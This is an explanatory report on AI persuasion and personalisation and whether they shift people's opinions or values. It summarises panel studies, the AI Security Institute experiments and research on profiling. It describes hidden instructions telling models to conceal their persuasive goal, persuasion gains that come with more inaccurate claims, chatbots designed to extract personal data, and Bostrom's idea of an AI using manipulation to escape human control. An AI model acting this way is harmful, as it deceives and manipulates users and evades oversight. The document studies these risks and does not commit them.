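# How personalised AI media and conversation could change human values

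## Beliefs, values and the concern about persuasive AI

AI systems can write lessons, stories, advice and arguments for an individual reader, and keep talking with that reader for years. Researchers have measured how far such content shifts people's opinions on particular questions, usually over days or weeks. They know much less about whether it changes values, the general standards people use to judge what matters, because values change slowly and for many reasons.

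Anna is an invented student who starts using an AI assistant at 19. It tutors her in economics and later coaches her through job applications, and on bad evenings she tells it things she tells nobody else. By 24 she supports a carbon tax that she used to oppose. She runs three times a week and likes it. She has also turned down a good job in her home town because she now thinks a person owes more to her own projects than to her parents' wishes, a view she would have called selfish at 19.

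Anna may have changed her view of the tax because she learned what it would cost her family, without any change in her values. The running is a habit she enjoys, and it need not reflect a change in values either. Her decision about the job is more likely to reflect one, but a single decision is weak evidence. A changed value should also affect other judgments, such as what she thinks of a friend who moves home to look after a parent, and it should last a year or two. Even then, the assistant may have had little to do with it, because people in their early twenties change anyway and nobody can observe how Anna would have changed without it.

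### What counts as a value

A belief is what a person takes to be true. An attitude is how far she favours or opposes a particular thing, such as a policy. A value is broader and steadier than an attitude. *Psychology and Value* (Steinert, 2023) quotes the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as "desirable trans-situational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles". Value change is therefore a lasting change in these principles, rather than a new opinion that someone reaches by applying the old ones.

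Suppose Anna has always thought it wrong to cause animals needless pain, but eats fish because she assumes they feel nothing. An AI assistant shows her evidence that fish do feel pain, and she stops eating them. Her belief about fish and her attitude to fishing have changed, but her moral standard is the same. Now suppose instead that she always knew fish feel pain but thought it didn't matter, and she comes to think that it does. Her standard has changed, though she has learned no new fact about fish. A survey question about fishing would record the same change in both cases, so a shift in opinion is weak evidence of a shift in values.

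*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes abstract values from three layers below them: momentary wants, practical goals, and longer-term commitments tied to a person's identity. Anna's running may have begun as a practical goal and become part of how she sees herself without changing her abstract values.

Persuasion is intentional influence through reasons, evidence or appeals that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation works by deceiving people, or by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement. Some researchers use one definition for both. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of advanced models, does this and treats a significant shift in opinion as the sign of success, so an honest tutor and a skilled liar can get the same score. Personalisation means choosing or writing content using information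 about the individual who receives it, and it can be used to persuade or to manipulate. For example, a tutor might remember which proof Anna failed to follow, and a sales script might open with her father's illness. These definitions don't settle which changes of value are acceptable. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that some are legitimate and others are not, and the tests for telling them apart need separate treatment.

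### Measuring values and reading effect sizes

Most research on personal values uses Schwartz's model. It has ten basic values, which fall into four groups around a circle:

- self-transcendence: universalism and benevolence
- self-enhancement: achievement and power
- openness to change: self-direction and stimulation
- conservation: security, conformity and tradition

Hedonism, the tenth value, sits between self-enhancement and openness to change. Values in groups on opposite sides of the circle conflict. Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere feel the conflict between openness to change and conservation, and between self-transcendence and self-enhancement.

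*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes the two main forms of these questionnaires. In the older one, people rate 57 value terms from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In the other, they read short portraits of invented people, such as a woman to whom "being very successful is important", and rate on a six-point scale how similar each person is to them.

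The circle can also help check whether a change in values is real. *The structure of intraindividual value change*, which drew on four studies that followed people over time, found that when one value rises, its neighbours rise slightly and the opposing values fall. If Anna has come to value self-direction more, she should value tradition and conformity less than she did. If her answer to only one question has jumped, that looks more like a new opinion or a passing mood.

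Studies report the size of such changes in two ways. A percentage-point effect is the difference between the average scores of a treated group and a control group on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose 1,000 people discuss a carbon tax with an AI and another 1,000 discuss gardening with it. If average support for the tax is then 55 in the first group and 50 in the second, the effect is 5 percentage points. That could mean everyone shifted by 5 points or one person in ten shifted by 50. The effect also depends on the comparison group. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a British government study in which AI models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. The effect compared with no persuasion would presumably be larger.

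An effect in standard deviations is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread of answers, which makes studies with different scales comparable. Suppose people rate the importance of helping others from 1 to 6, and the control group averages 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8, so about two-thirds of people fall between 3.7 and 5.3. If a course raises the treated group's average to 4.74, the effect is 0.24 ÷ 0.8 = 0.3 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average treated person then scores higher than about 62% of the control group, compared with 50% if the course had no effect. Points on a scale don't convert to standard deviations at a fixed rate. A five-point difference on a 100-point scale is 0.2 standard deviations when opinions differ widely and the standard deviation is 25, but 0.5 when most people agree and it is 10.

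### How stable adults are

The best evidence comes from panel studies, which put the same questions to the same people several times. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used one to test two accounts of how people arrive at their answers. In the active updating model, a person's answer y at time t is her previous answer plus whatever new considerations v have reached her since:

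y(t) = y(t−1) + v(t)

In the settled dispositions model she has a fixed baseline U, and current events push her off it only for a while:

y(t) = U + v(t)

The accounts differ on what happens after someone changes their answer between the first and second interviews. If people update their views, the new answer should tend to persist in the third interview. If they have settled dispositions, one of the first two answers was a temporary departure from their usual view, and the third is equally likely to match either.

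Kiley and Vaisey tested whether changes in people's answers last, using 183 questions from the US General Social Survey, which interviewed people three times at two-year intervals between 2006 and 2014. One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If their underlying views were settled, about half of them, or 129, would be expected to give the new answer again at the third interview, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the difference, about 18 people or under 1% of the sample, as showing lasting change. That count is low. If everyone whose change lasted kept the new answer and only the rest split evenly, the same figures would imply about 37 people, still under 2%.

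Results were similar on most of the 183 questions, with fewer than 1% of people showing lasting change over two years. The share never exceeded 5%, and 75 questions showed no evidence of updating. But all six questions on gay rights, a subject of intense public argument in those years, did show lasting change. Support for legalising marijuana also rose, but mainly because younger people replaced older ones. On a few questions, including general political outlook and whether most people can be trusted, signs of updating disappeared after age 30.

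These are mostly attitudes and habits, and a rate below 1% in two years can still add up over decades. For values themselves, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020 and compared how each person ranked nine values at the start and at the end. On a measure where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, the average was 0.61. Baby boomers averaged 0.64 and Millennials, the youngest group, 0.48.

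They also checked whether people kept their place relative to others on each value, and the results fit the idea of a baseline. Answers one to three years apart correlated at about 0.53, and answers twelve years apart at 0.44. If people's values had undergone new, lasting change between each survey and the next, on the scale that 0.53 suggests, the twelve-year correlation would have dropped close to zero. Much of the short-term movement must therefore be noise or temporary change.

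Smallenbroek and colleagues found that values settle later, at about age 40. In two German panels, which ran for 18 and 26 years, self-transcendence and conservation rose until around that age, while self-enhancement fell. The longer panel, a representative sample of 19,566 people, asked about life goals such as career success and having children. These questions come from a different tradition and match Schwartz's groups only roughly. Still, young adults changed most in both countries. Dutch Millennials came to rate self-direction more highly over the twelve years. Anna changed in roughly the same way, so it is hard to attribute her change to the assistant.

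Change within a person is common over long periods, but it is modest compared with the differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* covers 610 questions from seven surveys in five countries, and concludes that such change does not explain a large share of the systematic variation in answers.

### When values do move

Large changes in circumstances can shift people's values, though not reliably. Steinert reports that values changed more among Poles who moved to Britain than among police recruits or university students, perhaps because emigration affects so many parts of life at once. Finnish students put more weight on security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but only briefly. Five or six years after communist rule collapsed in central and eastern Europe, researchers found no significant effect on people's values.

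Deliberate attempts to change values sometimes work too. In one set of experiments that Steinert describes, people in effect persuaded themselves that benevolence mattered, and they valued it more for up to a month afterwards. In an older method, from the psychologist Milton Rokeach, people are shown that their conduct doesn't match the values they profess, and some then adjust their values to remove the discomfort. Such methods may work partly because people treat their values as truisms and seldom hear them challenged, so they may have few defences ready.

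Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, pooled 35 studies and found an average change in values of 0.33 standard deviations. Deliberate interventions produced changes of about 0.5, both for self-transcendence (six samples) and for self-enhancement (three). Results varied so much between studies that Pop and David decline to treat the average as a general effect. Most of the studies compared people before and after an event, so the measured change includes the effects of whatever else happened in between. The passing of time alone was associated with changes of between 0.28 and 0.46, at least as large as those for education in most groups of values. The interventions look like promising evidence that values can be changed deliberately, but with so few samples the size of the effect is uncertain.

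Steinert also describes five routes to value change that the psychologists Anat Bardi and Robin Goodwin proposed: priming (bringing an idea to mind unnoticed), adaptation to new circumstances, identification with others, the wish to be consistent, and direct persuasion. A leaflet can use one or two of these, while an assistant that has talked with Anna for five years could plausibly use all of them, and could point out her inconsistencies with examples from her own life. However, the events in Pop and David's review, which range from war and emigration to the birth of a child, do not include years of conversation with a machine.

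### From Bostrom to Altman

Concern about persuasive machines predates today's chatbots. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six abilities that would matter most to an AI seeking control of the world, including "social manipulation". According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, an AI could use this ability to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it wanted. Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a matching gain in power. This objection has some force for persuasion, because it requires a willing listener.

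Bostrom's scenario does not require anyone's values to change. A guard tricked into opening a door has the same values afterwards. The scenario also does not require manipulating many people. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) points out that manipulating a few key individuals could be enough for a catastrophe.

In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, forecast on social media that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). The forecast did not include an estimate of how many people would change their minds, or about what. Tadepalli accepts that models now out-persuade experts in studies, but found no evidence of a matching effect in elections or on social media.

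Two years later, Altman described a different danger in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. He hopes to offer an assistant that "gets to know you over your life", but fears that if the whole world talks to one model that keeps learning from those conversations, it could subtly convince everyone of something with no intention behind it. The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that in his experience as a professor, people are pretty hard to persuade. The panel studies mostly support Cowen, at least for adults over 30 and for the influences that existed when the surveys ran. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns of "super-persuasion" but also of the opposite problem, in which people become so wary of AI persuasion that they dismiss important new ideas that are true.

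For Altman's later fear to come true, three things have to happen in turn. The content has to change a person's opinion. That change has to reach her values, so that she judges other questions differently and goes on doing so. Then the values of a great many people have to shift in the same direction, without families, schools, employers and rival AI systems cancelling out the change. A 5-point shift in opinion after one conversation is evidence about only the first step.

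## How a single conversation changes an opinion

Most of the evidence on whether AI changes opinions comes from experiments in which people rate a policy, discuss it with an AI model for about ten minutes, and rate it again. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran two large sets of these experiments with university partners. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared different models and ways of arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Both studies mainly measured attitudes to British policies, usually within minutes of the conversation, and neither measured values.

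### One conversation, step by step

One issue in the 2025 experiments was whether Britain should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050, even if food, fuel and housing cost more as a result. Suppose Anna, who lives in Britain, takes part and is assigned this issue. She answers three questions about it on scales from 0 to 100, and her average is 40. Then she writes a few lines explaining that her parents already struggle to heat their house and that she doubts a government would protect families like hers.

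The model has received an instruction that Anna can't see. The model must argue for a specified position and strengthen her support if she already agrees. The instruction includes the line "Do NOT tell the user that your goal is to persuade them", according to the supplement to *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. It also includes a strategy, which the researchers assign at random. In Anna's case, the model must lead with evidence she is unlikely to know, cite studies and build a logical case without appealing to emotion.

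The model opens with figures on the price of wind power. Anna objects that cheap wind power hasn't lowered her parents' bill. The next reply explains how the price of gas can affect the price of electricity and describes a scheme to insulate older houses. She asks who would pay for the insulation, and the model answers. It generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so it can skip what she already accepts and address her concerns. Anna must complete two exchanges to collect her fee and can continue for up to ten. On average, participants completed seven exchanges in nine minutes.

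Anna then answers the same three questions again and averages 52, a shift of 12 points. She might have moved a little anyway, because she reconsidered or clicked carelessly, so the researchers measure the effect by comparison with a control group who had no persuasive conversation. Final ratings were 9.4 points higher than the control group's in the average version of the experiment, and 15.2 points higher among people who had started out disagreeing. Finally, the researchers tell Anna what the model was trying to do.

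The three experiments tested 19 models on 707 issues. They had 76,977 participants, but only 42,357 separate people, because some took part more than once. All were British adults who do online surveys for money. They were not a representative sample, but reweighting the main results to match the census on age, sex and education made almost no difference.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Conversing with an AI model changed participants' opinions more than only reading a message it wrote. A 200-word message moved ratings by 6.1 points if GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 if GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved them by a further 2.9 and 3.6 points, or about half as much again. Tailored answers may explain the difference, but a conversation also contains more text and takes more time, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects.

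Larger models were modestly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. The gain was 1.83 points among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, it was only 0.32 points, and the margin of error extended well below zero.

Size mattered so little among the companies' models probably because of differences in post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by 8.6 points, and its March 2025 version shifted them by 11.8. The later version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are both thought to be considerably larger. According to the fitted trend, a model would need about a hundred times as much computation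 to gain the roughly 3 points that separated the two versions.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They first tried imitation, training open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Then they tried a reward model, a separate model that scores candidate replies. They made it by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations whose results they knew, so that it learned to predict from a partial conversation how persuasive the whole would be. The system then worked as follows at each turn:

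1. The persuading model writes several possible replies to the conversation so far, 12 in one experiment and 20 in another.
2. The reward model scores each reply by how much it expects the reply to persuade this user at this point.
3. The system sends the reply with the highest score and discards the rest.
4. The user answers, and the process starts again.

The reward model scores 12 candidate replies in light of the conversation so far, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The persuading model itself doesn't change. The benefit depends on how accurate the scores are and how much the candidates differ. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average on a typical turn, and the best of 20 about 1.9. When the replies are nearly identical, the best is hardly better than the average.

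Using a reward model to choose among candidate replies increased the open models' effect on opinion by 2.32 points, from a base of 7.3. A small Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to 9 and matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of this size can run on a laptop, so limiting access to the largest models would not be enough to prevent the misuse of persuasive AI. Proprietary models gained only 0.63 points on a base of 9.8, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike. The researchers think a reward model could achieve more if it also chose between strategies, since theirs only compared replies written under the same strategy.

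The choice of strategy mattered about as much as the reward model. The researchers tested eight instructions, including a basic one that told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The instruction to supply facts and evidence did best, moving people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic one. Two strategies did worse than the basic instruction. One was deep canvassing, in which the model draws out the user's views and listens before it argues. The other was moral reframing, in which it presents the policy as serving values the user already holds. Moral reframing takes those values as given, so its poor result is weak evidence about whether a model could change them. Both strategies might work better for human persuaders, because people may find a human's sympathy easier to believe. Giving the model personal information about the user added only 0.43 points.

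### More facts, and more false ones

Because the factual strategy succeeded, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in the conversations. GPT-4o found 466,769, and its counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim per conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

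Newer models may make even more checkable claims per message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them, reused a persuasion instruction and 60 issues from the earlier experiments. Its chatbot made 2.01 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.70 in those experiments. The newer model is the most obvious reason, but the 0.70 figure is an average over all the earlier strategies and models, so the comparison is rough.

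An AI fact-checker rated 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments as more accurate than inaccurate, but accuracy usually fell when persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the factual strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. The table shows how other changes affected accuracy and persuasiveness.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
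|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Open models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Llama model told to invent evidence, compared with the factual strategy | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The last row suggests that false claims are a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. Telling a model to make up evidence led to more false claims but did not make it more persuasive. Across the experiments, false claims also added no persuasive effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. One plausible explanation is that a model that has to produce more facts soon runs out of those it can state accurately. The fabrication test was fairly weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims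 by only 2.5 percentage points.

The researchers then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, strategy and training. It was 15.9 points on average and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average version of the experiment.

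People seem to be poor at noticing inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was associated just as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A company that trained a model only on what users found convincing or informative would therefore get little warning that the model was becoming less truthful.

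### AI against skilled humans

Early comparisons between AI and human persuaders found little difference. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, the top of that range is about 2 points.

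The 12 comparisons behind that average vary a good deal. Seven used a single written message, and five used models from the GPT-3 family. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for the model and the topic, AI's persuasiveness relative to humans was 0.49 standard deviations higher in conversation than in single messages. They warn against relying on this result, because they estimated many effects from only 12 comparisons. The analysis also implies that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe.

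The 2026 experiments, which produced the roughly 5-point lead over debaters and canvassers mentioned earlier, were a much stronger test. Across four studies, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with either a human or one of several AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without being told which. In the first three studies, participants discussed one of ten policies for a median of 14 minutes, and the AI models used the factual strategy. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

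The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to world champion debaters. To find talented amateurs, Hackenburg and colleagues held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

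| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Even the most persuasive human, one of the coached debaters, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same two studies. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group.

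In the coaching trial, 43 debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any moment in those conversations and see what the AI would have written. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance. In the analysis designed for this comparison, AI's lead narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1.

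Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked much better. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. The researchers therefore made some of the AI models write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before replying. Their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The AI's advantage in these experiments depended on writing more and replying faster.

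This may also help explain the older results. Many of the studies in the meta-analysis compared single messages of under 200 words, which gives AI little chance to use its speed.

### Is it the information?

Hackenburg and colleagues think that AI is more persuasive than humans mainly because it can fit more checkable claims into a conversation. When slowed down, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The pattern also held among the humans alone. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans was no longer statistically significant.

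Participants' ratings are consistent with this. When the AI had to slow down, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell by only 6 or 7.

None of this shows that the claims themselves persuade people, because the researchers didn't vary the number of claims on its own. They varied strategies, models and speed, each of which changes other things too. A long list of claims might work because each one adds a little, because the list is more likely to include the one argument that matters to this person, or because people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The third possibility is the most worrying, since making more claims would then persuade people whether or not they weighed the evidence.

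The number of claims also seems to be only part of the answer. If each claim were worth 0.30 points, as in the 2025 experiments, going from 12 claims to 37 should add 7.5 points, but it added only 4.2. Extra claims probably add less as their number grows. The tie between the slowed AI and the coached debaters is harder to explain. Coaching raised the debaters' claims per conversation by about 1.6, or 54%, which implies an increase from roughly 3 to 4.6. The slowed AI made about 12 and still did no better. The debaters seem to have made each claim more persuasive, or to have done something else well that isn't measured by counting claims.

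People may also behave differently when they think they are talking to a machine. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was an AI chatbot and others believed it was a person, but an AI model wrote the replies in both cases, with instructions to argue against the participant's initial view. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

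This seems to be because people see little point in trying to change a chatbot's mind. In pilot studies, they rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. Anna might defend her view to a person partly in the hope of winning the argument, but she may let an AI's weak point pass and so never remind herself of her own reasons.

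This could explain some of AI's lead in the 2026 experiments. The researchers didn't tell participants who was human, but a 294-word reply that arrives in under a second is a strong clue. Participants also rated the slowed AI as more human, by 7.5 points out of 100. Slowing the AI may therefore have made it less persuasive in two ways, by reducing the information it gave and by making people more willing to argue back. An experiment that varied the label and the number of claims independently could separate these effects.

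Tomaino's explanation can't replace the one based on information, though. It doesn't explain why human persuaders who make more claims are more successful, or why some AI strategies work better than others when people know they may be talking to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that changes of opinion made without much thought tend to fade sooner. If AI persuaded people by discouraging counterarguments, its effects should have faded faster than those of human persuaders, but they didn't.

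Practical help and good manners may also help a conversation change someone's opinion. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a comparison in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. GPT-4 also recommended specific vegan brands and universities, agreed with people more often and was more pleasant to talk to. The humans were better at asking questions. Knowing what to buy may matter more to someone deciding whether to go vegan than hearing another argument.

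Warmth looks less important for opinions about policy. In 71% of the human conversations in the 2026 experiments, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. But these were single conversations with strangers about public policy. Warmth could matter more over months of conversation with an assistant a person has come to trust.

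The evidence supports information as the main explanation for AI's lead in these experiments, with people's reluctance to argue with a machine as a plausible second cause. This is partly reassuring, because it is reasonable to change your mind after hearing new evidence. It would be more reassuring if the evidence were reliably true and people had time to check it.

### From opinions to donations

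The fourth study in the 2026 set asked people to give up money, because they can change an answer on a rating scale without giving anything up. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI followed an instruction to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

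People who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI increased both the share of people who gave and the average amount donors gave. Participants also rated the AI higher on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, from stirring emotion to helping them plan what to do. We can't tell from these ratings which technique worked, because people who feel convinced may rate everything more highly.

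The study shows that AI's advantage can extend to behaviour, but the stakes were very low. Someone who gives away 21 pence of an unexpected pound may already have cared about distant children and learned only that a small gift does some good, so her donation doesn't necessarily mean she came to care more. When participants were offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

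### How much lasts

Changes in attitude lasted longer than the change in giving, but they mostly faded too. A month after the conversations in the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues again questioned some of the people who had talked with GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

The follow-up to the 2026 experiments covered 2,782 people, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead over them, 1.5 points, was still detectable. The researchers hadn't registered their plan for the follow-up in advance, but AI's lead remained when they adjusted for people who didn't return.

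The pattern fits the settled dispositions model in the panel research, in which people drift back to a stable baseline, but it is also consistent with a small lasting change. If 60% of the remaining effect disappeared every month, nothing measurable would be left after ten months, so the decline probably slows. However, the two follow-ups involved different models and people, so they cannot establish how the effect declines over time. They also measured what remained after isolated conversations, not after weekly conversations with an assistant that kept returning to the subject, which could sustain the effect or make people tired of the subject.

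Even a lasting change in these ratings would not show that anyone's values had changed. The success of the factual strategy suggests that many people were applying their existing values to new information, though the experiments can't confirm this. The follow-up surveys on attitudes covered only the policies people had discussed, so they could not detect the wider changes in judgement that a new value should bring.

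## What personalisation adds

A model can write a different argument for every reader at almost no extra cost, so many people expect AI to be unusually persuasive. Using personal information made messages only slightly more persuasive in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but other researchers have reported much larger gains. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the model knew about each person, what the researchers measured and what they compared the tailored messages with.

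### From personal facts to a tailored argument

Suppose a campaign group wants to win Anna over to the carbon tax while she still opposes it. A system that personalised its case would go through five steps:

1. It collects facts about her, or infers them from what she writes.
2. It predicts which argument is most likely to move her.
3. It writes that argument in words that suit her.
4. It observes her response, such as a reply, a click or an answer to a survey.
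5. It updates its predictions and starts again.

Most experiments stop after the third step, or allow the last two only within a single short conversation.

The result depends on the kind of facts the system has. If it knows only demographics, such as that Anna is a 19-year-old student, it might argue that her generation will live longest with a warmer climate. That is a guess from averages, and many 19-year-old students would be unmoved by it. If it knows about her personality, for example that she is outgoing, it might write in a livelier tone, but its case for the tax would probably stay the same. Her stated reasons are more useful. Once she has said that the tax would raise her parents' heating bill, the system can tell her about a rebate.

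A long memory of past conversations would contain all of this and a record of what has persuaded her before. An assistant might have stored that she distrusts official forecasts and that a worked example once changed her mind about rent control. Only tailoring based on this kind of memory makes full use of the fourth and fifth steps.

### What AI can find out about a person

Personalisation requires information about a person, which used to be expensive to gather. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online. When given intrusive questions about the families, relationships and whereabouts of consenting volunteers, the agents matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read dossiers about themselves rated them as highly accurate and gave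 a median estimate of 30 hours for a person to do the same work.

Some of the findings came from combining facts that were harmless separately. One agent worked out a home address from a family's email domain, which contained the house number and an abbreviation of the street name. The volunteer said, "I don't think this is recorded anywhere on the internet." Another dossier put two relationships on a timeline, and the overlap revealed an affair. Such discoveries were occasional, but the search costs so little that someone could run it on a great many people.

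An assistant may not need to search, because its users tell it so much. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review of two years of the institute's research, reports that models can infer hidden facts about people from conversation. Word choice and context can reveal a person's age, background or state of mind. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) points out that such clues accumulate across messages, so people find it hard to foresee how much they are disclosing. Anna may never mention that her parents are short of money, but her questions about cheap train tickets, grants and second-hand boilers would suggest it.

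A chatbot can also steer the conversation to draw out particular information, which a system reading old social media posts can't do. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) compared chatbots instructed to assess the user's personality, to chat naturally, or to act as a helpful assistant. One concern behind the design was that probing questions might make the conversation less pleasant.

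*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes a trial with 502 participants. Chatbots designed to extract personal information got people to reveal up to 12.5 times more of it, according to King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025). That was the largest increase, so the typical one was smaller.

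Still, someone could know many facts about Anna without knowing what would persuade her. Her home address could help a stalker find her, but it is little help in choosing an argument to persuade her to support a carbon tax. The persuasion experiments test whether personal facts improve that choice.

### Four sets of experiments

The most favourable results for personalisation come from four studies published in 2024, in which ChatGPT wrote advertisements and short political speeches for people with particular traits. The researchers used prompts of about a sentence, asking for an iPhone advert that would suit an outgoing person, for example, or a speech on climate change for someone who cares strongly about loyalty. They checked whether participants preferred the messages written for people like themselves. Of 33 such tests, 30 pointed in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.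 The studies had 1,788 participants, including 297 who were counted twice because they returned for the last study.

In that last study, ChatGPT wrote an advert for each person based on their most distinctive trait, which a personality test had measured months earlier. People who first saw a tailored advert for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one, on a scale that went up to $2,000. A tailored advert for trainers made no clear difference.

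Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested personalisation in debates in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They paired each of 900 people with either GPT-4 or another person for a ten-minute debate on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They assigned each participant a side to argue, regardless of the participant's own view. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

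In the best-known result, people debating a GPT-4 that had personal facts about them had 81.2% higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent than people debating a human who had no such facts. This figure combines the effect of facing an AI with the effect of personalisation. Without the facts, GPT-4 had an estimated advantage over humans of 21.9%, which was not statistically significant. Human debaters did no better with the facts than without them.

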